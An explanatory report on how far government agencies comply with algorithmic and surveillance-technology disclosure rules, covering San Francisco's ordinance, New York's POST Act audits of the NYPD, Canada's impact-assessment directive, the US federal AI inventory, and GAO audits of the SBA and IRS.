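# Do government agencies follow mandatory disclosure rules for algorithmic tools?

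## What the disclosure rules require and how compliance is measured

Public bodies use software to read licence plates, match faces, score benefit claims for fraud and sort visa applications. Since the late 2010s, a growing number of cities and national governments have required their own agencies to tell the public about such tools. Some rules only require an agency to publish a description of the tool, while others also require it to get another body's permission before using it. Compliance can look high or low depending on which tools the rule exempts and what the observer counts as compliance.

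Most of the rules fall into three types. A surveillance ordinance is a local law that requires city departments to disclose surveillance technology and, in many cities, to get the council's approval to use it. An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured questionnaire that rates the risk of an automated decision system and determines which requirements apply to it. An AI inventory is a list of an agency's AI uses, compiled and published at set intervals. An algorithm register is similar to an inventory, and is a public database in which government bodies describe the algorithms they use.

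### Surveillance ordinances

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2019), the city's legislature, added Chapter 19B to the municipal code in June 2019. The chapter defines surveillance technology as more or less any software or device meant to collect or process information that someone could tie to a person or group. It explicitly lists licence plate readers, gunshot detectors, body-worn cameras, crime-forecasting software and cell-site simulators (devices that imitate a phone mast to locate handsets).

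A department needs approval before it applies for a grant to pay for such a technology, and before it buys or borrows one. It also needs approval to use an existing tool for a new purpose or in a new place, or to make an agreement to receive data regularly from somebody else's cameras.

To get that approval, the department first writes an impact report, which covers how the technology works, where it may be deployed, what it costs, whether an outside vendor will hold the data, how it could affect civil liberties, and how other governments have fared with it. The use policy comes next. It is longer and has twelve required elements, including the permitted and forbidden uses, who may see the data, how long the department keeps it, which other agencies receive it, and what happens to staff who break the rules. Under the original text, the Committee on Information Technology, the city's governing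 body for technology, drafted the policy from the department's impact report. Departments have drafted their own since an amendment to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024).

The committee then considers the policy at a public hearing and recommends that the Board adopt, change or reject it. The department must post both documents at least 30 days before the Board first considers them in public. The Board approves policies by ordinance, which makes them local law. Its declared standard for approval is that the benefits outweigh the costs, the policy protects civil liberties, and the uses will not discriminate. After approval, the department has ten days to post the final policy on its website.

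The department must report within twelve months of approval and every second November after that (every November until the 2024 amendment). The report covers how the department used its surveillance technology, what complaints it received, where staff violated the policy, and what evidence there is that the technology works. When it passed the law, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2019) said these reports were needed so that legislators and the public could check that departments had kept to the safeguards.

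Different rules applied to technology that the city already owned in 2019. Departments had 60 days to list it. They had until 27 December 2019 to propose use policies for it, according to *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2025). They could keep using it until the Board acted, however long that took, and the auditors found 31 such technologies still without an approved policy. A tool can therefore be overdue for disclosure and still be in lawful use. The 2024 amendment replaced the old deadline with a backlog report every six months, so whether a policy is late depends on which version of the law applies.

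New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act requires the New York City Police Department (NYPD) to publish an impact and use policy for its surveillance tools, but not to get the policy approved. This one document serves the purpose of San Francisco's two. It covers, among other matters, the tool's capabilities, the rules for its use, data retention, outside access, training, internal audit, health effects and potential disparate impacts. For a new technology, the NYPD must post a draft at least 90 days before first use. It posted its first drafts, for the tools it already had, in January 2021, and the public had 45 days to comment. The department considered the comments and made the revisions it saw fit. That April, it sent the final versions to the mayor and the Speaker of the City Council, neither of whom had a vote. If the NYPD later enhances a technology or uses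 it in a way it has not disclosed, it must publish an addendum.

The difference matters for measurement. In New York, a complete and punctual document satisfies the procedure. In San Francisco the same document, without a vote of the Board, would normally leave a department in breach if it bought something new. (The police have had more latitude since March 2024, when voters allowed them to use a new technology for a year before submitting a policy.)

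Cities are still passing laws of this kind. Hughes reported in November 2026 that the Anchorage assembly had approved reporting and oversight requirements for police drones, AI programs and licence plate readers (*Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance*).

### Impact assessments

Canada's federal rule is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since April 2019. It applies to any system, whatever its technology, that makes or helps an official make an administrative decision about a client. Broadly, this means a decision under statutory powers that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets rules for the federal administration, and the Secretariat is its staff. The directive is an internal instruction with no statute of its own, but departments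 must follow it, and the Treasury Board can use the Financial Administration Act to impose consequences on those that do not.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making can apply to a system even when a human makes the final decision. Examples of covered systems in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* include systems that estimate the probability of fraud in a transaction, summarise a client's file for an officer, or filter job applicants before interview. The directive can also apply to systems that do not use AI. A hand-written set of rules is covered if it replaces or assists judgment, but a program that only applies an age limit fixed in a regulation is not.

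For each covered system, the department fills in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool, an online questionnaire. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points and cover matters such as the kind of decision, the reversibility of its effects, the sensitivity of the data and whether the algorithm's outputs can be explained. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation through consultation, data quality, privacy protection, audit trails and the client's means of appeal. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum (62 points), the department deducts 15% from the risk score.

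The resulting percentage puts the system at one of four impact levels. For example, a system that scores 95 of the 169 risk points, or 56%, is at level III. With at least 62 mitigation points, its score drops to 80.75, or 48%, which puts it at level II. The 2023 text of the directive sets different duties for these two levels.

| Impact level | Score | Final decision | Staff training | Approval to operate |
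|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | System may decide alone | None | None required |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | System may decide alone | Documentation | None required |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A human decides | Documentation and courses | Deputy head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A human decides | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

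Other duties also increase with the level. From level II upward, the department must tell clients in plain language that it is automating the decision in whole or in part. It must also either consult at least one qualified outside expert or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At level IV, the minimum rises to two experts. For the lowest-risk systems, the department only has to publish an explanation of common results, but at higher levels it must explain the particular decision to any client it refuses a benefit.

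Departments complete the questionnaire twice, once when design begins and again before launch, so that the answers match the system they built. They must publish the final version, in English and French, on the government's open data portal before the system goes into production. They must also publish the expert review or a summary of it and, later, information on how well the system meets its objectives.

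All of this depends on the department's own answers. Staff who do not know the answer to a question are instructed to pick the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to a risk question makes a system look safer. The Secretariat oversees compliance and answers queries, but the published file is mainly the department's account of itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that departments also send the Secretariat a summary of how each system meets the directive before launching it, and that the Secretariat publish a digest every year.

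### Inventories and registers

The American federal inventory of AI uses is based on an executive order, a statute and a White House memorandum. Civilian agencies began listing their AI uses under Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2020. A president can revoke an executive order, but Congress put the inventory into statute with the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, part of that year's defence authorisation law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, sets the detailed requirements. It issued its current memorandum, M-25-21, in April 2025 and rescinded the Biden administration's version at the same time.

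The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires each agency to list its AI uses at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version. Each entry covers one "use case", a specific purpose for which the agency uses AI, so one product can have several entries. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to file by 22 December 2025 and publish by 28 January 2026. An entry states, among other things, what problem the AI is meant to solve, what it outputs, who built it, whether it involves personal data and what stage it has reached. The list must include uses still in development and those retired since the previous list. An agency without any AI must post a notice saying so, so that outsiders don't have to guess why it has no list.

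For high-impact AI the memorandum goes well beyond listing. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to public services, or health and safety. OMB presumes that fifteen categories of use qualify, including the identification of criminal suspects, the diagnosis of patients and the detection of benefit fraud, and an official who thinks otherwise about a particular use must say so in writing. Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to apply seven minimum practices:

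- testing before deployment, under conditions that reflect expected real-world outcomes;
- an AI impact assessment, which someone inside the agency but outside the development team reviews, and which the official accepting the risk signs;
- continued monitoring for adverse effects;
- training for the people who operate the system;
- human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, for people whom a decision affects;
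- a way for users and the public to give feedback.

An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the AI, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement for that particular use. The officer has to find in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency reports each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publishes a summary of it. The memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so citizens cannot sue under it. San Francisco, by contrast, gives affected people a private right of action, which lets them sue over a breach once the city has had 30 days to correct it.

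Britain requires disclosure through government policy rather than statute. In February 2024, ministers made the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing an algorithmic tool, mandatory for government departments. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) extends the duty to arm's-length bodies that serve or routinely deal with the public. Departments and these bodies must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that interacts with the public directly, once the tool reaches the pilot stage. The standard is only recommended for the wider public sector, including local councils and police forces.

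The Dutch government opened its national algorithm register in December 2022 as a voluntary database, and ministers promised to make registration compulsory later. In Australia, a government policy in force since September 2024 requires most federal agencies to make transparency statements describing how the agency as a whole approaches and uses AI. The statements do not have to list individual tools, so even when an agency complies fully, it may be impossible to tell what share of its tools it has disclosed.

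### What exemptions do to the count

A tool is in scope if it meets the disclosure rule's definitions and is not exempt. Compliance calculations exclude all other tools, and there can be many of them.

Some exemptions depend on the type of tool and others on the agency that owns it. San Francisco exempts 17 categories of tools, from office printers and parking-ticket devices to police dispatch systems. The city's District Attorney and Sheriff can also exempt a technology by certifying that compliance would obstruct an investigation or prosecution. The San Francisco Controller's Office counted 26 exempt technologies at the District Attorney's office and 22 at the Sheriff's. GPS location tracking is exempt when the Sheriff uses it but covered when the police or probation departments do. Canada's directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency because of the agency's founding statute.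 It also excludes national security systems and any system from before April 2020 that the department has not significantly modified since. The U.S. Defense Department and intelligence agencies do not have to file an inventory.

Some exceptions are temporary. In an emergency that risks death or serious injury, a San Francisco department may use an unapproved technology for up to seven days, but it must send the Board a written report within 60 days of the start of the emergency. Federal agencies can run small, short pilots of high-impact AI without following all the minimum practices, but they must still list the pilots in the inventory.

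An American agency may report a use to OMB but leave it off its public list if a ground such as a freedom-of-information exemption applies. OMB does not accept avoiding embarrassment as a reason. British officials decide what to withhold by considering what the department would release if someone made a freedom-of-information request for the full record. They usually obscure a few details and only rarely publish nothing. A withheld tool remains in scope and its agency may be fully compliant, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from a tool that the agency failed to report. A waiver excuses an agency from a safeguard but does not by itself hide the tool.

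In nearly all these cases, the agency makes the initial decision about whether the rules cover its own tool. San Francisco departments answer a set of screening questions before each technology purchase, and federal agencies decide for themselves whether a use counts as high-impact. Agencies therefore have a large influence on how many tools count as covered, which is the denominator others use to measure their compliance.

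### Five tests of compliance

The simplest test of compliance is whether the agency filed anything. Anyone can check this online, and it is a sensible first test for an agency-wide document such as an inventory or a transparency statement. But an agency with fifty tools passes even if it lists only one of them.

Calendar deadlines, like OMB's in December and January, are easy to check against the date of posting. Most of the other rules tie disclosure to an event. The NYPD must disclose a tool 90 days before first using it, Canadian agencies must disclose a system before it enters production, and San Francisco departments must disclose before even applying for a grant. These deadlines are harder to check because the observer needs the date of the event, which usually only the agency has.

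Coverage is the share of in-scope tools that have been disclosed, which is what most people mean when they ask whether agencies comply. Measuring it requires a list of tools from a source other than the disclosures themselves, such as contracts, budgets, court files or an auditor's own search. It also requires deciding what counts as one tool. The NYPD's policy on situational awareness cameras used to cover three kinds of remote-controlled robot. In February 2026 the department published separate policies for them, so the number of policies rose although there were no new robots. For the federal inventory, agencies may report twenty common office uses of AI, such as drafting documents and transcribing meetings, as a group rather than individually.

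An adequacy test assesses whether a disclosure's content is good enough. One method is to check for required elements, such as the twelve in a San Francisco use policy. This is reproducible but lenient, because a statement that a tool has no disparate impact counts as covering that element even if nobody investigated. Judging the substance is closer to the rule's purpose, but two careful readers may well disagree. A disclosure that includes every required element but lacks substance is symbolic compliance, which means meeting a rule's formal demands without serving its purpose.

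The last test is whether disclosure affected a decision, and the evidence available depends on the rule's design. San Francisco's Board votes, Canada's Treasury Board must approve level IV systems, and American agencies must stop using high-impact AI that falls short of the minimum practices unless they have a waiver, so refusals, conditions and shutdowns could all leave a record. The POST Act requires no comparable decision, but its effects can show in differences between draft and final policies. The NYPD reports that it strengthened its first policies after public comment, for example by clarifying when it needs a court's authorisation. That changes the rules for using a tool, but not whether the department has it. Under either kind of rule, there is hardly any record of tools that an agency quietly dropped to avoid explaining them in public.

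### A worked example

A hypothetical city has 40 surveillance tools, of which 10 are exempt and 30 are in scope. Departments have filed documents for 24 of the 30 and filed 18 of those on time. A reviewer finds 9 of the 24 adequate.

| Measure | Tools | Share of the 30 in scope | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 24 | 80% | 60% |
| Filed on time | 18 | 60% | 45% |
| Adequate | 9 | 30% | 22.5% |

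The city's compliance rate is 80%, 60% or 30%, depending on how compliance is measured. The public can properly scrutinise 22.5% of the city's surveillance tools when the total includes the ten exempt tools, which break no rule.

Between 10% and 30% of the tools complied fully, meaning their filings were both on time and adequate. The table's totals don't give an exact rate. Six filings were late, so at least three of the nine adequate ones were on time, and possibly all nine were. A reviewer would have to record both results for each tool to narrow the range.

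How tools are sampled also affects the figures. An auditor who samples only tools with documents on file will find 75% on time (18 of 24) and 37.5% adequate (9 of 24), because the six tools without documents could not be selected. Real audits face this problem. The San Francisco Controller's Office tested the approval procedure on one technology at each of 11 departments, which it chose from the 22 that already had an approved policy. Such a sample can show how well departments carry out the procedure once they are in it, but not how many tools bypass it.

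The city's coverage could also rise without any new disclosures. If its lawyers concluded that five of the six missing tools were exempt, coverage would rise from 80% to 96%, or 24 of 25. If the auditor had relied on the city's own list of tools, and that list had left out the same six, coverage would have been 100%.

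## Official audits of city surveillance ordinances

San Francisco and New York each require an official to audit compliance with the city's surveillance law. San Francisco's auditor is the Controller, the city's chief financial officer. New York's is the Inspector General for the NYPD, who works within the Department of Investigation, the city's anti-corruption agency. Both can question staff and request internal records, so they have more evidence than an outsider who reads only the published documents. They have still learned much more about the documents than about how departments use the tools.

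### San Francisco's audits of 2021 and 2025

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors requires the Controller to audit departments' use of surveillance technology every year and check whether each department follows its approved use policies. In August 2021, the Controller's Office announced an audit in *San Francisco Needs To Improve The Way It Oversees Its Procurement* (2021), with recommendations meant to strengthen protection for the public, make the city's inventories more accurate and save departments time. The audit can have revealed little about whether departments followed their use policies, because the Board had adopted the first one only the month before.

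In its October 2025 audit, the San Francisco Controller's Office tested the approval procedure on one technology at each of 11 departments. It also tested annual reporting on one technology at each of 12 departments whose policies the Board had approved in 2021. These 12 owed reports for both 2022 and 2023. The auditors also interviewed staff and studied the arrangements in Portland, San Jose and Santa Clara County.

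The auditors chose both groups for practical reasons rather than at random, so the results describe those departments and do not give a citywide rate. The 12 departments in the reporting test had also received approval early and may have been better organised than the rest. Because each department contributed one technology, the police had no more weight in the results than an office with a single set of cameras.

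### The backlog of older tools

The largest gap the auditors found was a backlog of 31 older technologies without an approved use policy, which they counted from the city's inventories rather than a sample. The police held 22 of these, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots for special operations. The police did have approved policies for licence plate readers, surveillance cameras and ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound.

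By August 2024 the city had 53 approved use policies. If each policy covers one technology, 63% of the 84 known technologies had a policy. This is a rough estimate at best, because some policies may cover several tools and the 84 exclude any tool that a department never listed.

The Committee on Information Technology blamed the delay on short staffing, departments' uneven capacity and the pandemic. It had received no extra money to implement the ordinance and had assigned one full-time employee to the work. The committee extended the December 2019 deadline by 90 days. After that it granted no more formal extensions and focused on getting the Board to approve policies.

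Short staffing at the committee would have slowed every department, but the police account for 71% of the backlog. They may have been slower than other departments, or they may have owned more tools in 2019. The audit does not include the totals by department needed to determine which.

### Reports that arrive on time and say little

Most departments did not follow the approval procedure exactly. The auditors thought this did little harm because a use policy also goes through the ordinary process for making a city law, in which the Board posts the draft on its own website, a committee reviews it and the full Board votes twice. Elsewhere in the report, though, they wrote that late or missing posts on departments' websites reduced transparency and deprived people of the chance to comment before a policy became law. These two judgments are hard to reconcile. The draft was public, but a resident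 who checked only the department's website could have missed it.

All 12 annual reports arrived on time. They are meant to let the Board judge whether a technology is worth its cost and the risk to privacy, but some gave too little information for that. In its report on drones, the Fire Department wrote only that "The technology has been used according to policy." The homelessness department said its cameras had kept shelter clients safe but gave no data. The police gave the number of alerts from their gunshot detection system but did not analyse how many were real.

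For comparison, the auditors reproduced San Jose's figures for its own gunshot detection system in 2023.

| Period | Real gunshots | False alerts | Duplicates | Unknown | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February to 7 July | 61 | 42 | 6 | 20 | 129 |
| 8 July to 31 December | 111 | 9 | 4 | 17 | 141 |
| Total | 172 | 51 | 10 | 37 | 270 |

San Jose council members can see from these figures that false alerts fell from 33% of all alerts to 6% during the year, though not how many gunshots the system missed. San Francisco supervisors have only the number of alerts, so they cannot tell whether the system is usually right.

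The auditors also examined six police reports on emergency use of unapproved technology. Four met the 60-day deadline, one was 8 days late and another was 45 days late. The police said staff had taken extra care over the report that was 8 days late because it was their first of this kind. They said the other was late because staff had been unsure whether the ordinance covered the incident. The auditors accepted both explanations.

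The auditors could find only those six reports on departments' websites, all posted by the police. The ordinance does not require departments to post these reports, and nobody in the city keeps a central list of emergency uses. The auditors did not investigate whether other departments had used technology in an emergency, so the two late reports do not show how many uses went unreported.

### Exemptions and the San Jose model

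The District Attorney's office has 26 exempt technologies and the Sheriff's office has 22, for a total of 48, nearly as many as the city's approved use policies. The exempt tools at both offices include facial recognition software, and those at the Sheriff's office also include drones and body-worn cameras. In the letters certifying their exemptions, the two offices argued that impact reports and use policies would show criminals how to avoid detection.

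The auditors objected that these exemptions depend on who owns a tool and not on how risky it is. A device that anonymously counts people entering a park must go through the same approval process as a drone capable of facial recognition. The auditors suggested the city could require policies and reports from the criminal justice offices but keep the sensitive parts confidential. They also recommended the Board amend the ordinance so that the level of oversight could depend on the risk.

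San Jose's Digital Privacy Office already rates each proposed use by its effect on people, the sensitivity of the data and whether people get notice or give consent. The office can usually approve a low-risk use without a use plan, San Jose's version of a use policy. A medium-risk use needs a plan, which the city posts for public comment. A high-risk use also needs community meetings and a review by the City Council. San Jose had four full-time employees and one part-time employee on its privacy and AI team, while San Francisco had one.

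San Jose's office also checks how departments use their tools. For 2023, it reported examining access logs, accuracy and programme summaries to verify that the police were following their plans for gunshot detection and licence plate readers. San Francisco's audit tested procedures and reports but included no similar check of whether a tool's use followed its policy.

The San Francisco auditors based their account of San Jose on its handbook, its published reports and interviews with its staff. They did not audit San Jose, so the comparison shows that its system is better designed and its reports are better, but not necessarily that it has better compliance. The Digital Privacy Office also helps departments write the plans that it later checks, so it is not an independent auditor. A system that requires no plan for low-risk uses will publish less about them, which is a problem if the office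 underestimates a risk.

San Francisco's Board rejected the recommendation to amend the ordinance. It replied that the committee had already adopted a risk-based approach in practice, and that the city treats all surveillance technologies as having risk for equity and consistency. This reply does not address the auditors' point that the law treats a people counter like a drone. The auditors marked the recommendation as contested and said they would reassess it in a future audit.

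The City Administrator accepted the other five recommendations. In September 2025 she designated the committee as the body that can set standards for departments. She also promised to decide by June 2026 whether the committee had enough staff. By the end of September 2026, the committee was to tell departments that annual reports should show whether the benefits justify the costs and risks.

### How general wording defeated New York's audit

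Each year, New York's inspector general must audit police use of surveillance technologies against the published impact and use policies, report any known or suspected violations, and recommend changes to the policies.

For the first report, in November 2022, the office read all 36 policies, reviewed the licence plate reader policy section by section, and studied facial recognition and social media analysis tools in depth. It also interviewed police officials, supporters of the POST Act and technology experts. In *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022), the New York City Department of Investigation concluded that the police had "largely complied" with the duty to issue policies, but that it could not carry out the audit of use.

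Vague wording in many of the policies made violations hard to identify. These policies had identical passages about who could see the data and how long the police would keep it, which did not clearly identify the agencies or the periods. If a policy allows sharing with only two named agencies, an auditor can search the records for transfers to any other agency. But if it allows sharing with other law enforcement agencies in general, almost any transfer to a police force complies. The inspector general therefore gave up on the first two parts of the task for that year and recommended more specific policies.

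The act was part of the problem because it required the police to disclose any disparate impact of the policy on protected groups, but not of the technology. A department could comply without discussing whether a tool affects some groups more than others. Five of the 36 policies also addressed the technology's effects.

### Two verdicts on the same policies

In 2021 the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York advocacy group, accused the police of violating the act. The inspector general reached a milder verdict by applying a lenient test, whether the police had issued policies that included each category of information the act requires. Supporting an accusation of violation requires a stricter test, such as whether the content under each heading is adequate or whether every tool has a policy.

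The inspector general's findings on coverage were closer to the critics' position than the phrase "largely complied" suggests. The police had grouped related technologies under single policies. The inspector general read the act as requiring a policy for each technology and called the police interpretation contrary to the act's intent. The police replied that separate policies were unnecessary because many of the tools worked in the same way, and that the act did not require an inventory of every technology. They also cited time constraints and operational considerations.

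The report made 15 recommendations, 11 of which remained rejected until early 2026, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General* (2026). The rejected recommendations included issuing a policy for each technology and naming the outside agencies that could receive data.

### How a robot came under a camera policy

One example of the dispute over grouping is Digidog, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that climbs stairs and sends live video and sound to its operator. The police tried out an early version in 2021 and retired it that April after a public backlash. They later bought two new ones and announced them at a press conference on 11 April 2023. They published no new policy or addendum because they believed their 2021 policy on "situational awareness cameras" already covered the robot.

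Besides recording video with its cameras, Digidog can enter places that a fixed camera cannot, transmit sound in both directions and, with an arm attached, move objects. A camera policy might be enough for the video, but not for these other abilities. Anyone looking for the police department's rules on robots would also have had little reason to open a document about cameras.

Grouping also affected the public's right to comment, because the advance notice and comment period apply to policies for new technologies. For four other tools introduced in 2023, the police published addenda to existing policies, the first on the day of the press conference. The Legal Aid Society, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, complained to the inspector general that June. It argued that the tools were new technologies and therefore needed new policies and a chance for the public to comment.

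In May 2024, the New York City Department of Investigation agreed with the critics about Digidog (*DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report*, 2024). It agreed with the police about the form of the other four filings but found the content of all four deficient.

| Tool | What it does | What the police filed in 2023 | Inspector general's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
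| Digidog | Remote-controlled robot with cameras | Nothing new | Should have had its own policy |
| K5 | Autonomous security robot | Addendum | Lacked health and safety information |
| StarChase | Attaches GPS trackers to moving vehicles | Addendum | Lacked specific rules, safety information and the types of data shared |
| IDEMIA | Phone app that collects and compares fingerprints | Addenda | Said too little about data retention and access |
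| Augmented reality app | Shows police data about the place a phone camera points at | Addendum | Said too little about data retention and access |

Under the report's criteria, tools can be grouped only if they are substantially similar in what they can do and how officers use them, and if the policy names each one. This rule is workable, but someone must still decide what counts as similar.

### Drones and the missing flight records

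The next audit, in December 2024, covered drones. By then the police had about 100 of them and had reportedly flown more than 4,000 missions in a year. The inspector general's staff met with police officials and compared the drone policy with operating manuals, purchasing records, training materials and federal aviation rules.

The New York City Police Department's drone policy required officers from one technical unit to operate and supervise every flight. The New York City Department of Investigation found in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General* (2024) that at least five other parts of the police department, including the Transit Bureau and the Counterterrorism Division, had run their own drone programmes without that unit's involvement. The policy also did not mention that the drones could fly autonomously, make three-dimensional maps, carry two-way communication or break windows.

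The inspector general still could not assess whether the flights complied with the policy, because the police had supplied deployment records only for the Transit Bureau. In 2022, vague wording had prevented an audit of use.

The NYPD (2025) accepted all ten recommendations in March 2025. For the rule on who may fly drones, the recommendation was to change the policy to describe what the police were already doing. This makes the policy accurate, which is the main purpose of a disclosure law, but it also lets a department that has broken its own published rule return to compliance by rewriting the rule. In San Francisco, where a use policy is an ordinance, a department would have to ask the Board to change it.

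### The 2026 rewrite and the latest audit

The inspector general published no general POST Act assessment in 2025. But an October 2025 report on the police database of alleged gang members found that the database's policy needed clearer rules on how the police add, renew and remove names.

After the New York City Council amended the POST Act, the police published revised versions of all their impact and use policies on 4 February 2026. The city's Department of Investigation then reassessed the 32 recommendations from its three reports on the act.

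| Report | Recommendations | Implemented | Partly implemented | Accepted in principle or under consideration | Rejected | No longer applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| May 2024 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| December 2024 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

None of the 18 recommendations had counted as fully implemented before that review. The inspector general attributed many of the changes to the amended law, so the audits alone don't explain them. For more than three years, the police had declined to follow the inspector general's recommendation to write a policy for each technology. They revised how they grouped the technologies after the Council legislated.

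The new documents are more specific, but the inspector general graded them fairly generously. It had recommended an individual policy for Digidog and counted that as done, but the NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026) covers Digidog together with two tracked robots, PackBot and Avatar. This probably meets the similarity rule from 2024, since the policy names and describes all three. The policy also requires officers to log the date, place, purpose and operator of each deployment, which would give a future auditor something to check. The section on outside access still contains a sentence about data from "situational awareness cameras", apparently left over from the old policy.

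Some of the remaining gaps affect audits of how the police use surveillance technology. The police still reject the May 2024 recommendation that every policy include a way to track whether officers use the technology as described. They have agreed in principle to a system for recording each time they give surveillance data to an outside agency, but have not yet finished it.

The newest audit, published on 17 November 2026, concerns facial recognition. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* reports that the inspector general again found that the police largely comply with the POST Act, but also found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. The police said they were reviewing the report.

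The audit includes a letter from the Legal Aid Society about Trevis Williams, whom police arrested in April 2025 after using facial recognition. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and said the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6 inches. He spent two days in custody before the case was dismissed. The Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving the technology in five years. These cases are consistent with the finding on compliance because the POST Act regulates what the police publish, and a department can publish a complete policy for a tool that still leads officers to the wrong person.

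### What a self-reported inventory can miss

San Francisco's backlog figure came from departments' own inventories, which the committee reviewed, so it includes only tools that a department listed.

A newer tool can be left off the list if someone answers the pre-purchase screening questions incorrectly. It can also be left off if an agency acquires it without a purchase, such as through a free trial or a loan from another agency, because the screening may never happen.

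New York's inspector general now has an itemised list of surveillance technologies from the police, which it first requested in 2022. The police also send updates twice a year and have reported no new acquisitions. To verify this, the inspector general needs other evidence, such as contracts, invoices or grant applications. The office has checked purchasing records for drones, so it can do this for individual tools. But the police have refused to supply the data access and retention terms in their contracts with surveillance vendors, which the office could have compared with the published policies.

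An agency can also publish a complete list that hides a tool under a broad heading. For years, an auditor checking whether "situational awareness cameras" had a policy would have found one without learning that it also covered walking robots. Digidog attracted attention because the police presented it at a press conference. If they had deployed it quietly, nothing in the published documents would have shown that they had bought the new model, because they had not issued an addendum.

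## Government audits of national AI inventories and registers

Most national audits of AI disclosure start from a list that the agency wrote itself, a weakness they share with San Francisco's backlog figure. They differ in how far the auditors looked beyond that list.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published several audits of agencies' AI inventories. In 2023 it checked the inventory entries of 20 agencies. Its 2026 audits of the Small Business Administration and the Internal Revenue Service examined each agency's records more closely and found tools missing from the inventories.

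### Twenty agencies in 2023

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered 23 large civilian agencies. For fiscal year 2022, 20 of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, of which only about 200 were in operation. The other three reported none.

GAO compared agencies' AI inventory entries with the federal instructions for writing them. Five of the 20 agencies gave comprehensive information for every use they listed. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as an entry that did not give the tool's stage of development or indicate whether the agency could release it to the public. Two agencies listed uses they later decided were not AI.

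An agency counted among the 15 if even one entry was incomplete, so an agency with hundreds of entries was more likely to fail than one with three. The result therefore does not mean that three-quarters of the entries were defective, and it provides no estimate of how many tools the agencies had left out.

GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories, but by the summer of 2024 it had not closed any of the recommendations. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had submitted their 2023 inventories, and GAO again found gaps in them. Transportation had submitted one that followed the previous year's instructions. Several agencies said they would make the corrections in their next inventory, due that December, once the White House had finished its new guidance.

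### The agency that thought it had no AI

The Small Business Administration (SBA) was almost certainly one of the three agencies that reported no AI. GAO included it in the audit, and the agency believed through 2023 that it had nothing to report.

GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026) identified a machine-learning tool missing from the SBA's AI inventory. The agency had adopted the tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes. Officials had missed it because they had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer.

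In 2024 the SBA introduced a form for any part of the agency to report its uses of AI, and its internal list that year had 21. The SBA said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December 2024, but it never did. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether the agency had sent its list to OMB. The staff responsible had left, and nobody had documented the procedures or the main decisions.

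The SBA broke the rule by publishing nothing. GAO did not identify which of the 21 uses the SBA had to publish and which it could have withheld, so not every omission was necessarily a breach. Some of the uses had never gone into operation, but that alone would not have excused leaving them out, because OMB's rules also cover pilots and tools still in development.

In March 2025 the SBA paused all its AI uses so that new managers could review them against new executive orders. It posted its first public inventory on 12 March 2026, six weeks after the deadline (SBA, 2026). The inventory listed seven uses, all with operational dates in 2025, but officials told GAO that all seven were at an early stage and did not yet involve end users, so the pause was still in force. Someone who checked only that the date field was filled in would have concluded that the SBA had seven working AI tools.

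The SBA accepted GAO's recommendation to write procedures for its AI inventory and decide who is responsible for it. A bill in the U.S. Congress would give the SBA 45 days from enactment to submit a plan for disclosing its AI.

### The tax service's two lists

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps an internal AI inventory and publishes part of it through the Treasury, its parent department. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, GAO auditors compared the two versions, then looked for tools missing from both.

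In December 2024 the IRS's public list had 49 AI uses and its internal inventory had 107, so the public could see 46% of the uses the IRS knew about. Agencies may withhold uses they consider sensitive, some research projects and some common commercial products, so the gap is not in itself a breach. By June 2025 the internal inventory had grown to 126 active uses, and the IRS had marked 65 of them as sensitive or as research exempt from reporting. The IRS could therefore comply fully by publishing the other 61, slightly less than half of the inventory.

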